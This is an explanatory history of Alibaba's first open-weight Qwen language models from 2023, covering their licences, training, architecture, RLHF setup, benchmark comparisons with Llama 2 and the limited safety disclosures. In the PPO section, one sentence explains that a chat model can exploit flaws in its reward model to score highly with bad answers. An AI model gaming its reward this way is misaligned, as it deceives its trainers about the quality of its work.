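# Alibaba's first open-weight Qwen models: Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Qwen-72B (2023)

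## August 2023: Alibaba releases Qwen-7B

Qwen is a family of large language models from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The name is short for Tongyi Qianwen, Alibaba's name for both the models and the chatbot that runs on them. Between August and November 2023, the company released four of these models for anyone to download: Qwen-7B on August 3, followed by Qwen-14B, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-72B.

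The number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with the text so far to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them over a huge body of text until the predictions become good. The trained values are the model's weights. More parameters usually make a model more capable and always make it more expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single good graphics card. A 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 144 gigabytes, which requires two of the large data-centre cards of the time.

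A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict the next token. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. To make an assistant, called a chat model, developers train the base model further on conversations. In the model card for a later generation, Qwen advised users to train its base models further rather than generate text with them directly. Base models appeal to other developers because they can use them to build their own models.

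A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. It can also publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then run and alter the model on their own machines, and the company cannot recall the copies. "Open source", a term from software, also requires a licence that lets anyone use the work for any purpose, and the materials needed to rebuild it, which for a language model would include the training data. Alibaba did not publish its training data, and its licence has restrictions. Most people in 2023, including Alibaba and Meta, still called such releases open source. The licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB more accurately lists Alibaba's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* under "Proprietary Free".

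### Who had published weights by mid-2023

Alibaba announced Tongyi Qianwen on April 11, 2023, as a closed model, keeping the weights in-house. Alibaba Cloud (2023) said it would build the model into all of Alibaba's business applications, beginning with the workplace app DingTalk and the smart-home brand Tmall Genie. Companies in China could join a beta test, and developers there could apply to try an API. Customers could fine-tune the model on their own data, but only inside Alibaba's cloud.

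On July 18, Meta released Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters that most companies could download and use commercially for free. Its predecessor, LLaMA, had leaked in March. *China's LLMs Open Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits that leak with setting off a wave of open models that were strong in English, but there were no equally strong open models for Chinese.

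China already had open models when Alibaba released Qwen-7B. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, lists GLM-130B as open source, although applicants had to state their background and intended use. Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the start-up Zhipu had released that model in August 2022. By the summer of 2023, Zhipu and Tsinghua had also published the much smaller ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM2-6B, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published InternLM-7B. Baichuan, a start-up led by the founder of the search engine Sogou, had released models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger Baichuan model was free for academics, but commercial users needed a licence.

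Alibaba was not the first Chinese developer to publish weights. Fan (2023), in *Alibaba Cloud makes 7-billion-parameter LLM models open sourced*, overstated the case by calling it the first tech company to join the open-source ecosystem, without qualification. The Business Standard's *Alibaba rolls out open-sourced AI model to take on Meta's Llama 2* made the more careful claim that this was the first time a big Chinese tech company had open-sourced its large language model. TechNode and The Decoder reported much the same.

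Even that version needs qualifying because of two earlier models. The first is PanGu-α, a Chinese model from April 2021. PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the project page of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, lists two Huawei units among the team's main members and offers the weights of the 2.6- and 13-billion-parameter versions for download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The page is undated, and the team was still deciding how to give outsiders access when it published its paper, *PanGu-α* (2021). But *Psy-LLM* (2023), a July 2023 paper on AI counselling, marks only the 200-billion-parameter version as not open source, so the smaller ones were very probably out before Qwen-7B. The second is PolyLM, a multilingual model that Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, released in July 2023. Wei, Wei and colleagues trained it in sizes of 1.7 and 13 billion parameters and put it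 on ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models (*PolyLM*, 2023).

PanGu-α was a joint project under a state laboratory, and PolyLM was a research model. Qwen-7B belonged to the family of models that Alibaba was selling to customers, and Alibaba released it under its own name. In that narrower sense, Alibaba was the first of the Chinese technology giants to publish the weights of its own large language model.

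### What came out on August 3

Alibaba Cloud released two models that Thursday, the base model Qwen-7B and the chat model Qwen-7B-Chat. According to TechNode Global, which carried the company's statement, Alibaba Cloud published the code, weights and documentation on ModelScope and on Hugging Face, the US site that hosts most open models. The Hugging Face upload history (Qwen, 2023) begins the same day, and the weights file is among the first entries.

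Alibaba told reporters that it had not openly released larger versions of Tongyi Qianwen. The Business Standard noted that the company did not give the size of the largest. Alibaba described the two models it did release as small versions meant to help small and medium-sized businesses start using AI. A business could download Qwen-7B, adapt it and run it on its own hardware or on hardware rented from Alibaba.

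The Qwen team wrote on the original Hugging Face model card, the page describing the model, that Qwen-7B was trained on more than 2.2 trillion tokens of text. They said the text came partly from public collections and partly from web pages and other sources that Alibaba had gathered itself.

The company's statement gave a context length of 8,000 tokens, which is the amount of text the model could take into account at once. According to the card, handling text of that length well required three adjustments to how the model processes position and attention. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. On scientific papers, the model without the adjustments scored 3.78 with 2,048 tokens of text, 39.35 with 4,096 and 469.81 with 8,192, which is close to useless. With all three, the score at 8,192 tokens fell to 3.49.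 Users had to switch on two of the adjustments in a settings file, so someone who ran Qwen-7B on a long document without doing so could get much worse results than the announcement suggested.

### The first scores against Llama 2

Most of the card is test results for the base model. Four of these tests come up repeatedly in Qwen's history.

MMLU has multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and C-Eval has multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. Both give four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems that take several steps, and only the final answer counts. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions from descriptions, and its score is the share that pass automated tests on the first attempt. The model sees five solved examples before each MMLU or C-Eval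 question, eight before each GSM8K question, and none in HumanEval.

These are the percentages that the Qwen team published in August 2023, with four of the open models it chose for comparison and the larger of the two Baichuan models:

| Test | Qwen-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | ChatGLM2-6B | InternLM-7B | Baichuan-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.7 | 45.3 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
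| C-Eval (test set) | 59.6 | not given | not given | 51.7 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | 51.6 | 14.6 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 24.4 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 12.8 |

Qwen-7B beat Llama 2 7B, and also Llama 2 13B, which is almost twice its size, on every test where the model card has scores for the models being compared. Its lead over Llama 2 13B on MMLU was under two points, and the Llama model scored higher on the humanities part of that test, 52.8 to 51.5. In mathematics, Qwen-7B solved three and a half times as many problems as Llama 2 7B.

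The team also compared Qwen-7B with closed models in Chinese. It scored 59.6 on C-Eval, above ChatGPT's 54.4 and the 54.2 of Claude v1.3, an early model from the US company Anthropic. On the harder C-Eval questions, ChatGPT was slightly ahead, with 41.4 to Qwen-7B's 41.0. The card also has a translation test between Chinese and English, where the models Qwen-7B beat include PolyLM-13B, which Alibaba had released a few weeks earlier.

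All of these figures come from Alibaba itself. The wide lead on GSM8K also raises the question of contamination, or whether the training text included test problems or close copies of them.

### The licence

The terms are in Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), dated August 3 and quoted here from the copy the company later uploaded with Qwen-72B. Qwen's *LICENSE Commit History* (2023) shows that the licence file was not added to Qwen-7B's Hugging Face page until September 24, but the press had already reported the licence's main condition on the day of the release.

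Much of the licence's text evidently draws on two earlier licences. The sentence that grants rights follows, nearly word for word, the one in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, released sixteen days earlier, and the rules on redistribution borrow from the Apache licence.

Clause 2 of Alibaba's agreement lets anyone use, copy, change and distribute the models worldwide without paying. Clause 3 requires anyone who distributes them to include the agreement and a copyright notice and to mark the files they have changed. They may put their own terms on their modifications as long as they also follow Alibaba's.

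Clause 4, the one newspapers reported on, requires anyone who uses the models commercially in a product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users to request a separate licence from Alibaba. Meta's threshold for Llama 2 is 700 million, counted only once, in the month before the model's release, across everything a company and its affiliates offer. A start-up that passes 700 million users years later does not need a separate licence under Meta's clause, so in practice the clause shuts out firms that were already that large in June 2023. Fortune (2023) found it an odd fit with the altruistic tone in which Meta had announced Llama 2 as open source. Alibaba's clause has no such cut-off date. On a plain reading, a company that builds on Qwen and later passes 100 million users must request a licence, which Alibaba does not promise to grant.

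Under clause 5, users must obey export controls and other applicable law, and they may not use the models or their output to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Qwen. The second rule limits the common practice of training a new model on an existing model's answers, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. Meta has the same rule for Llama 2, so a researcher who followed both licences could not use either model's output to improve the other.

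Under clause 6, users own their modifications but lose the licence if they sue claiming that the models or the models' output infringe their rights. In clause 7, Alibaba disclaims all warranties and accepts "no responsibility for the safety or stability" of the models or their output. It owes users no support or updates, and they must cover its costs if a third party sues over their use of the models. Anyone who breaks the agreement can lose the licence under clause 8 and must then delete the models. Under clause 9, Chinese law governs disputes, and the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, hear them. Meta's terms are similar on most of these points, but specify California instead of Hangzhou.

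The licences differ most on misuse. Meta's includes an acceptable-use policy with a long list of prohibited uses of Llama 2, including weapons development, malware, disinformation, the unlicensed practice of medicine and passing its output off as human work. It also requires people to tell their own users about known dangers. Alibaba's agreement has no such list, only a general duty to follow the law. The practical effect is debatable, since neither company can see what people do with a downloaded file. But Meta could point to a broken rule and withdraw the licence, whereas Alibaba would first have to show that someone had broken a law or another term of the agreement.

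It is also unclear whether smaller companies had to apply for commercial use. The licence sets no extra requirements for businesses with fewer than 100 million users, and Alibaba said in its August statement that the models were free for such companies. But on the model card published with Qwen-72B later that year, Alibaba Cloud asked people with commercial plans to fill in an application form, without exempting smaller companies.

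### China's new rules on generative AI

Alibaba released Qwen-7B twelve days before China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies had issued the measures on July 10.

The measures might not have applied to it anyway. They cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without providing such a service, according to the English translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 17, which sets the heaviest duty, services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The April draft was stricter and would have required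 an assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023).

No article mentions published weights, so it is unclear whether releasing them counts as providing a service. Article 22 counts access through an API as a service, which would cover the hosted Tongyi Qianwen, but a downloaded model is run by the person who downloads it. The more natural reading is that Alibaba could publish the weights without an assessment, and that the duties would fall on whoever used them to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. That operator would have to keep the output in line with "Core Socialist Values", as Article 4 requires, and remove illegal content. This is an inference from the wording, and a regulator could have taken another view. Nothing in Alibaba's announcement suggests that the company chose the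 date with the rules in mind.

Alibaba opened its hosted model, Tongyi Qianwen, to the general public on September 13, almost six weeks after the smaller Qwen-7B became available to download. The opening suggested regulatory approval, according to Reuters' *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to the public* (2023), and Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) cites a statement from Alibaba's cloud unit that the authorities had approved the model's registration. At the time, Alibaba also promised another open release soon, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba opens Tongyi Qianwen AI model to the public to drive adoption* (2023).

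## September 2023: Qwen-14B and the technical report

Alibaba's next open text-only model, Qwen-14B, was twice the size of Qwen-7B. Epoch AI's database entry *Qwen-14B* dates the model to September 24, 2023, the day Qwen (2023) posted its model card on Hugging Face. Alibaba published a base model and a chat model, Qwen-14B-Chat, and replaced the August version of Qwen-7B with a better one. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), published on September 28, describes how the team built the models. It also covers a 1.8-billion-parameter model that Alibaba did not publish until November, and mentions Qwen-VL, an already released model built on Qwen that takes images as well as text.

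### The training data

The team trained the models on up to 3 trillion tokens of web pages, encyclopedias, books and code, much of it in English and Chinese. They did not name individual sources or say how much of the data came from each.

The Qwen team extracted the text from web pages, identified its language and removed exact and near-duplicates. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair to find near-duplicates would be impractical, so the team used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short fingerprint resembling those of similar documents, and locality-sensitive hashing, which groups the fingerprints so that the team only had to compare likely matches. They then filtered out low-quality text using fixed rules and scores from several models, including some that detected offensive content. They also checked samples by hand and repeated text from certain sources so that Qwen would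 be trained on more of it.

The team also included instruction data, meaning tasks written out with their answers, in the pretraining data because earlier research had found that this improves a model's performance when it is given few or no examples. Qwen-14B was therefore trained on questions with answers before it was tuned as an assistant. This makes the distinction between base and chat models less clear, and it may explain part of Qwen-14B's lead on tests in question-and-answer form.

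Instruction data can also contain test questions, so Bai and colleagues removed every instruction sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test set they used. This filter would miss reworded questions, and they describe it only for the instruction data, which was a small part of the data that could have contained test questions.

### A vocabulary that makes Chinese cheaper

A model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token takes about the same amount of computation. The team started with OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4, which has roughly 100,000 entries. They added common Chinese characters and words, plus entries for other languages, for a total of about 152,000.

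LLaMA's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, few of them Chinese. Its tokenizer splits any character missing from the vocabulary into bytes, usually three, and each byte becomes a token. Qwen's tokenizer represents a common Chinese character, and often a whole word, as one token. The same Chinese text therefore takes less computation to process, and more of it fits into the context length. The team compared tokenizers on a million documents per language, and Qwen's used fewer tokens than those of LLaMA, Baichuan and InternLM in most languages.

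The larger vocabulary takes more memory because the model stores a row of numbers for every entry. Qwen keeps these rows in two tables, one for input tokens and one for predicting output tokens. In Qwen-7B, the two tables contain 2 × 151,851 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.2 billion parameters.

### Llama's design, but not its weights

Qwen is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer first gathers information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then processes every token separately. The team adopted LLaMA's version of this design and lists five modifications, but LLaMA already had most of them, including the method of encoding position and the functions used inside each layer. The clearest change is a small addition to the attention calculation of learned constants, called biases, which are meant to help the model with texts longer than those in its training.

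| Model | Hidden size | Attention heads | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 2,048 | 16 | 24 | 2.2 trillion |
| Qwen-7B (updated) | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 2.4 trillion |
| Qwen-14B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 3.0 trillion |

The hidden size is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Qwen-7B matches LLaMA 7B on all three dimensions in the table, as Qwen-14B does LLaMA 13B. Qwen-14B's larger vocabulary accounts for its extra billion parameters.

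Despite the resemblance to LLaMA, Alibaba trained Qwen's weights from scratch instead of starting from Meta's. It used its own data and a vocabulary incompatible with LLaMA's weights. The team trained on passages of 2,048 tokens in batches of 4 million tokens, so Qwen-14B took about 750,000 updates to cover about 3 trillion tokens. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion.

### How the models handle longer texts

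A model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens breaks down on longer ones, as the August model card had shown for Qwen-7B. Bai and colleagues fixed this with three techniques that need no further training and apply only when the model is running. The report describes these techniques only in words, so the formulas below are the standard ones, and Qwen's exact settings may differ.

The first technique, NTK-aware interpolation, changes how the model encodes position. In attention, the model compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. LLaMA and Qwen rotate both by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. Each attention head in Qwen has 128 numbers, which form 64 pairs. Per token, pair *i* (from 0 to 63) turns by

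θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/128) radians.

The fastest pair rotates one radian per token, which helps distinguish neighbouring tokens. The slowest rotates only about 14 degrees over 2,048 tokens, but at 8,192 tokens it reaches 54 degrees, an angle the model never encountered in training.

A simple remedy is to slow every pair down by a factor of four, but then neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart. NTK-aware interpolation raises the base of the formula instead. For a text *s* times the training length, the new base is

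10,000 × s^(128/126).

With 8,192 tokens, *s* is 4 and the base becomes about 40,890. The fastest pair still turns by one radian per token, while the slowest turns at a quarter of its old speed, so it again ends up at 14 degrees. Qwen uses a "dynamic" version that adjusts the scale in steps as the text grows, so short texts are unaffected.

The second technique, LogN scaling, sharpens the model's attention, which spreads more thinly as the number of tokens grows. It multiplies the query–key scores by log(n)/log(2,048), where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. For 8,192 tokens, the factor is 13/11, or about 1.18.

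The third, window attention, lets each token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. The team found that the lower layers handled long texts worst, so they gave those layers shorter windows than the higher layers.

Interpolation alone cut Qwen-7B's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from 469.81 to 3.66. Adding LogN scaling lowered it to 3.56, and adding window attention lowered it to 3.49. These two additions helped more at 16,384 tokens, where interpolation alone gave 5.71 and all three techniques gave 4.32. For Qwen-14B at 8,192 tokens, the three together cut perplexity from 334.65 to 3.18.

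The Qwen-7B figures are identical to those on the August card, so they evidently come from the original model. Qwen lists a sequence length of 8,192 for the updated Qwen-7B-Chat, which suggests the team trained it on longer passages. However, the technical report gives 2,048 for all models.

Low perplexity also does not prove that a model can use information from thousands of tokens earlier, because nearby text is often enough to predict the next token. A test of summarising Chinese texts that average about 15,000 tokens is more informative. Qwen reports that the updated Qwen-7B-Chat scored 16.6 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 16.0 for a long-context version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time.

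### From base model to assistant

The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the base models on human-annotated conversations. They marked each turn with special tokens that do not appear in the pretraining text, so the model could not confuse a speaker label with an ordinary word. The model learned to predict only the assistant's replies. This stage ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, with a peak learning rate less than a hundredth of that in pretraining. Bai and colleagues do not give the number of conversations.

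They then turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which requires a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them. They built it from a Qwen base model of the same size and first trained it on a very large set of answer pairs, each labelled with the preferred one. This step is called preference model pretraining. A standard way to train such a model is to treat the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

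1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores it gives the two answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

The team then fine-tuned the reward model on a smaller, more carefully labelled set. They sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for both diversity and complexity. Qwen models of different sizes wrote the answers, annotators scored them, and the team used the scores to pair the answers.

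On a test set of Qwen's own answers, the finished reward model picked the preferred answer 74.8% of the time, up from 62.7% after preference pretraining alone. Guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was lower, at 69.7%, on answers from models that had already been through RLHF. That figure is more relevant to the next stage, in which the reward model scores answers from a model as RLHF changes it. The training after preference pretraining also slightly lowered accuracy on two sets of preferences from Anthropic. The larger drop was from 76.5% to 74.0%.

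Finally, the team used the reward model to train the chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. It involves four models:

- The policy model is the chat model in training, which writes two answers to each prompt.
- The reward model scores the answers.
- The value model estimates the score to expect, so that the policy model learns from answers that do better or worse than that. The team trained it alone for 50 steps before they let the policy model change.
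- The reference model is a fixed copy of the chat model from before PPO.

The reference model is there because a chat model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, earning high scores with bad answers. In the usual form of PPO for language models, training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference:

reward − 0.04 × log(π/π_ref),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and reference models assign to the answer. The 0.04 is Qwen's setting. The team used learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the value model, and limited changes in the value estimates with a clip value of 0.15. When writing answers, the policy model chose from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

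Alibaba's Qwen team also mixed in ordinary pretraining text during RLHF to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during this training. Giving this text too little weight barely reduced the loss, while giving it too much kept the model from learning people's preferences.

### Did people prefer the result?

The team tested the chat models on 300 Chinese instructions covering knowledge, language, creative writing, coding and mathematics. Three annotators ranked the answers to each, and the team counted wins, ties and losses against GPT-3.5. The RLHF version of Qwen-14B-Chat clearly beat the SFT versions of both Qwen models, but did worse than GPT-4.

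This is decent evidence that RLHF made the answers more appealing to Chinese readers, though not necessarily more accurate. Alibaba chose the instructions, and Bai and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed or whether they favoured longer answers. In one of the published examples, the RLHF model correctly identified the world's tallest wooden tower but wrongly added that it was a UNESCO World Heritage site. In another, it solved a geometry problem that GPT-4 got wrong. The team called for a more extensive and rigorous assessment.

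The released chat models were also very probably the SFT versions rather than the RLHF ones, so people who downloaded Qwen-14B-Chat probably did not get the version that had done best with the annotators. On the card for the updated Qwen-7B-Chat, Qwen writes only that it used "alignment techniques". But the card's scores for Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat match those in the technical report, where Bai and colleagues attribute the benchmark results to the SFT models. They call the RLHF version Qwen-Chat-RLHF, a name that Alibaba did not use for the published weights.

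### Qwen-14B against Llama 2

Bai and colleagues compared the base models on seven tests: the four from August plus MATH (competition mathematics problems), MBPP (short Python tasks) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Test | Qwen-7B (updated) | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.2 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| C-Eval | 63.5 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K | 51.7 | 61.3 | 29.6 | 63.3 |
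| MATH | 11.6 | 24.8 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| HumanEval | 29.9 | 32.3 | 18.9 | 29.9 |
| MBPP | 31.6 | 40.8 | 30.3 | 45.0 |
| BBH | 45.0 | 53.4 | 45.6 | 64.9 |

Qwen-14B beat Llama 2 70B, a model five times its size, on C-Eval, MATH and HumanEval. It trailed on the other four benchmarks, including MMLU and, by more than 11 points, BBH. Its largest lead was on C-Eval, a Chinese test, which is unsurprising because Meta had not optimised Llama 2 for Chinese.

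Qwen-14B also beat Llama 2 13B on all seven tests. In the appendix, however, Llama 2 13B scored higher on four English tests. Three of those leads were a point or less, but on LAMBADA, which involves predicting a missing word in a passage, Llama 2 13B won by 76.5 to 71.1. The team also wrote that Qwen-7B surpassed Llama 2 13B, which is true on six of the seven tests in the table but not on BBH.

For rival models, the team used whichever score was higher, the developer's own or the one from the evaluation platform OpenCompass. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Qwen-14B ties with LLaMA 65B and ranked ninth of 26 tracked models at its release. This index is only a partly independent check, since several scores on Epoch's page match Alibaba's after rounding.

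The updated Qwen-7B improved on the August version mainly in Chinese and programming, while its GSM8K score barely moved. The chat model gained more. According to Qwen, its GSM8K score rose from 41.1 to 50.3 and its HumanEval score from 24.4 to 37.2. Qwen also offered a compressed version of the chat model with four-bit weights, which needed 8.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 17.0 to read a 2,048-token text. The compressed version lost less than a point on MMLU, C-Eval and GSM8K, but its HumanEval score fell to 29.9.

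### Using tools

The team also trained the chat models to use other software, with about 2,000 examples that Qwen had largely generated. In Alibaba's own Chinese test, Qwen-14B-Chat chose the right tool 98% of the time, against 95% for GPT-4. When no tool was needed, it called one anyway 2.4% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4 and 75% for GPT-3.5. The team conceded that the test might be too easy.

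In a harder test, the models wrote and ran Python code to solve problems. Qwen-14B-Chat answered 58.4% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 8.3% for Llama 2 13B's chat model, 47.3% for GPT-3.5 and 82.8% for GPT-4.

### What Alibaba disclosed about safety

Bai and colleagues mention two safety measures. They filtered the pretraining data for offensive or inappropriate content, and they included annotated examples about violence, bias and pornography in the fine-tuning data. They do not say how many examples there were or how they trained the model to respond to requests on these subjects. The report has no section on safety and no results from safety tests.

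A post on the forum LessWrong at the time, *Alibaba Group releases Qwen 14B parameter LLM*, called it "extremely disappointing" that Alibaba had released the model without reporting its data sources, assessing its potential for misuse or red-teaming it (having people try to provoke harmful behaviour). The criticism is fair based on the published record, although Alibaba may have run tests that it did not disclose.

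Meta had published much more about safety two months earlier, in its Llama 2 paper. A full chapter covers the training data, the safety fine-tuning, red-teaming by more than 350 people and human ratings of the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. The paper also includes scores for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. Meta designed and ran these tests itself, so they do not show that Llama 2 was safer than Qwen. But a business choosing between the two could look up how often Llama 2's chat models had given unsafe answers in those tests, while Alibaba offered no comparable figure for Qwen-14B-Chat.

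## Qwen-72B, Qwen-1.8B and the comparison with Llama 2

Alibaba's last open text models of 2023 were Qwen-72B and Qwen-1.8B, the largest and smallest of the four. Qwen (2023) put the model card for Qwen-72B on Hugging Face on November 30. Fan (2023), in *Alibaba unveils new Tongyi Qianwen AI language model*, dated the unveiling to Friday, December 1, while Alibaba Cloud's own article dated the announcement to a Monday, presumably December 4. The company released Qwen-1.8B at the same time, along with Qwen-Audio, which takes sound as well as text.

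Both text models came in base and chat versions. The chat versions could follow a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, for example to make the model play a character or keep to one task.

### Qwen-1.8B: small enough for a phone, but only for research

Alibaba Cloud presented Qwen-1.8B as a cheap model for research that could run on a phone, even with a poor network connection or none. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-1.8B-Chat* model card, a compressed version needs less than 2 gigabytes of memory to run, rising to about 3 when it generates 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuning takes at least 6 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming graphics card could provide.

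In Alibaba's tests, Qwen-1.8B-Chat beat the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a model almost four times its size, on three of the four main benchmarks. It scored 55.6 to 31.9 on C-Eval, 33.7 to 26.3 on GSM8K and 26.2 to 12.2 on HumanEval. Llama 2 scored higher on MMLU, the English knowledge test, by 46.2 to 43.3.

Qwen-1.8B also had the strictest terms of the four models. On its model card, Alibaba Cloud opened the code and weights for research but asked anyone planning commercial use to contact the company, whereas the Qwen-72B card allows commercial use.

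The restriction confused people who used the next generation, Qwen1.5. In *License clarity, please* on Hugging Face, the developer computerdarren asked whether the new 1.8-billion-parameter model could be used commercially. The developer quoted a clause limiting it to non-commercial purposes, but according to the project's GitHub page, users did not need to request commercial use.

### A context of 32,000 tokens

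Qwen-72B has a context length of 32,768 tokens, four times that of Qwen-1.8B and eight times Llama 2's 4,096. The team had extended the context length of earlier Qwen models only at inference. For Qwen-72B, they raised the base of the rotary position embedding during training, so the model learned with the slower rotations that long texts require. LogN scaling is off in the model's configuration file.

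Alibaba Cloud measured the model's perplexity on scientific papers at 2.83 for 8,192 tokens, 2.73 for 16,384 and 2.72 for 32,768. The model's predictions thus improved slightly as the text got longer, whereas the first Qwen-7B's became much worse without its three adjustments.

Alibaba Cloud also gave the chat model a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must retrieve a piece of information hidden in a long text. The company reports that Qwen-72B-Chat did this accurately wherever the information was placed, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. L-Eval, a set of questions about long texts, more directly tests reasoning over a whole document, which is harder than finding one fact. Qwen-72B-Chat averaged 62.3 on L-Eval, against 60.7 for a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token context. Each model won three of the six tasks. Qwen-72B-Chat's lowest score was on the code task, where it scored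 6.7 and GPT-3.5 scored 12.2.

As with Qwen-7B, the default settings did not match the advertised context length. The chat model's settings file sets a window of 6,144 tokens, which limits how much of the earlier conversation the standard chat function passes to the model. Users who wanted to include more had to raise the limit.

### Why Qwen-72B needs 144 gigabytes

Qwen-72B's 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model card lists this as the minimum memory needed to run the model, which requires two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 cards. Alibaba Cloud measured 144.69 gigabytes when the chat model generated 2,048 tokens from a one-token prompt.

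Longer texts take more memory because the model stores a key and a value for every token in each of its 80 layers, so that later tokens can attend to it. Each key or value consists of 8,192 numbers, so each token adds 2 × 80 × 8,192, or about 1.3 million, numbers, which take up 2.6 megabytes. A full context of 32,768 tokens therefore adds about 86 gigabytes. In Alibaba's measurements, a 6,144-token input raised total use to 181 gigabytes, and the company used four A100s to test the full context.

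Compressing each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, reduces the parameters to 36 gigabytes. The model card gives a minimum of 48 gigabytes of memory, and Alibaba measured 48.86. Much of the difference probably comes from the stored keys and values and from the vocabulary tables, which this kind of compression usually leaves at two bytes per number. The compressed model fits on one A100, where it produced 11.7 tokens per second, compared with 8.5 for the full model on two A100s with the same software.

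The compression reduced accuracy only slightly. Qwen-72B-Chat's score stayed at 80.1 on C-Eval and fell from 74.4 to 73.4 on MMLU, from 76.4 to 75.3 on GSM8K and from 64.6 to 61.6 on HumanEval. Even so, few people had a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory at home. McKay's *Alibaba Unveils Three New Open-Source AI Models to Advance Research* gave the impression that compressed versions of both new models could run in under 3 gigabytes, but that is true only of Qwen-1.8B.

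### Alibaba's comparison with Llama 2 70B

Alibaba Cloud compared the base model with Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model, and with Yi-34B, a model half the size from the Chinese start-up 01.AI. The model card covers ten tests: the seven from September, CMMLU and GaokaoBench, both in Chinese, and AGIEval, a set of questions from Chinese and English exams.

| Test | Qwen-72B | Llama 2 70B | Yi-34B |
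|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.4 | 69.7 | 76.3 |
| C-Eval | 83.3 | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| CMMLU | 83.6 | 53.6 | 82.6 |
| GaokaoBench | 87.6 | 23.3 | 68.3 |
| AGIEval | 62.5 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 63.5 | 67.9 |
| MATH | 35.2 | 12.0 | 15.9 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| MBPP | 52.2 | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| BBH | 67.7 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| Average | 66.4 | 45.7 | 58.0 |

Qwen-72B beat Llama 2 70B on every test. Its three widest leads, of 30 to 64 points, were on the three Chinese tests. Without those tests, its average lead falls from 20.7 points to 11.3, which is the better measure for anyone who does not need Chinese. On BBH, which tests difficult reasoning, it led by less than three points.

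The scores on GaokaoBench, which is based on China's university entrance exam, also look unreliable. Qwen-14B scored 52.7, almost ten points below the smaller Qwen-7B, although it beat Qwen-7B on the other nine tests. This suggests that something besides knowledge affected the scores, such as how the models formatted their answers.

Alibaba's figures for Llama 2 70B had also changed since September. In the technical report, Bai and colleagues gave it 29.9 on HumanEval and 45.0 on MBPP, compared with 26.2 and 39.6 on the new model card. With the older figures, Qwen-72B still leads on both programming tests, but by 5.5 and 7.2 points instead of 9.2 and 12.6.

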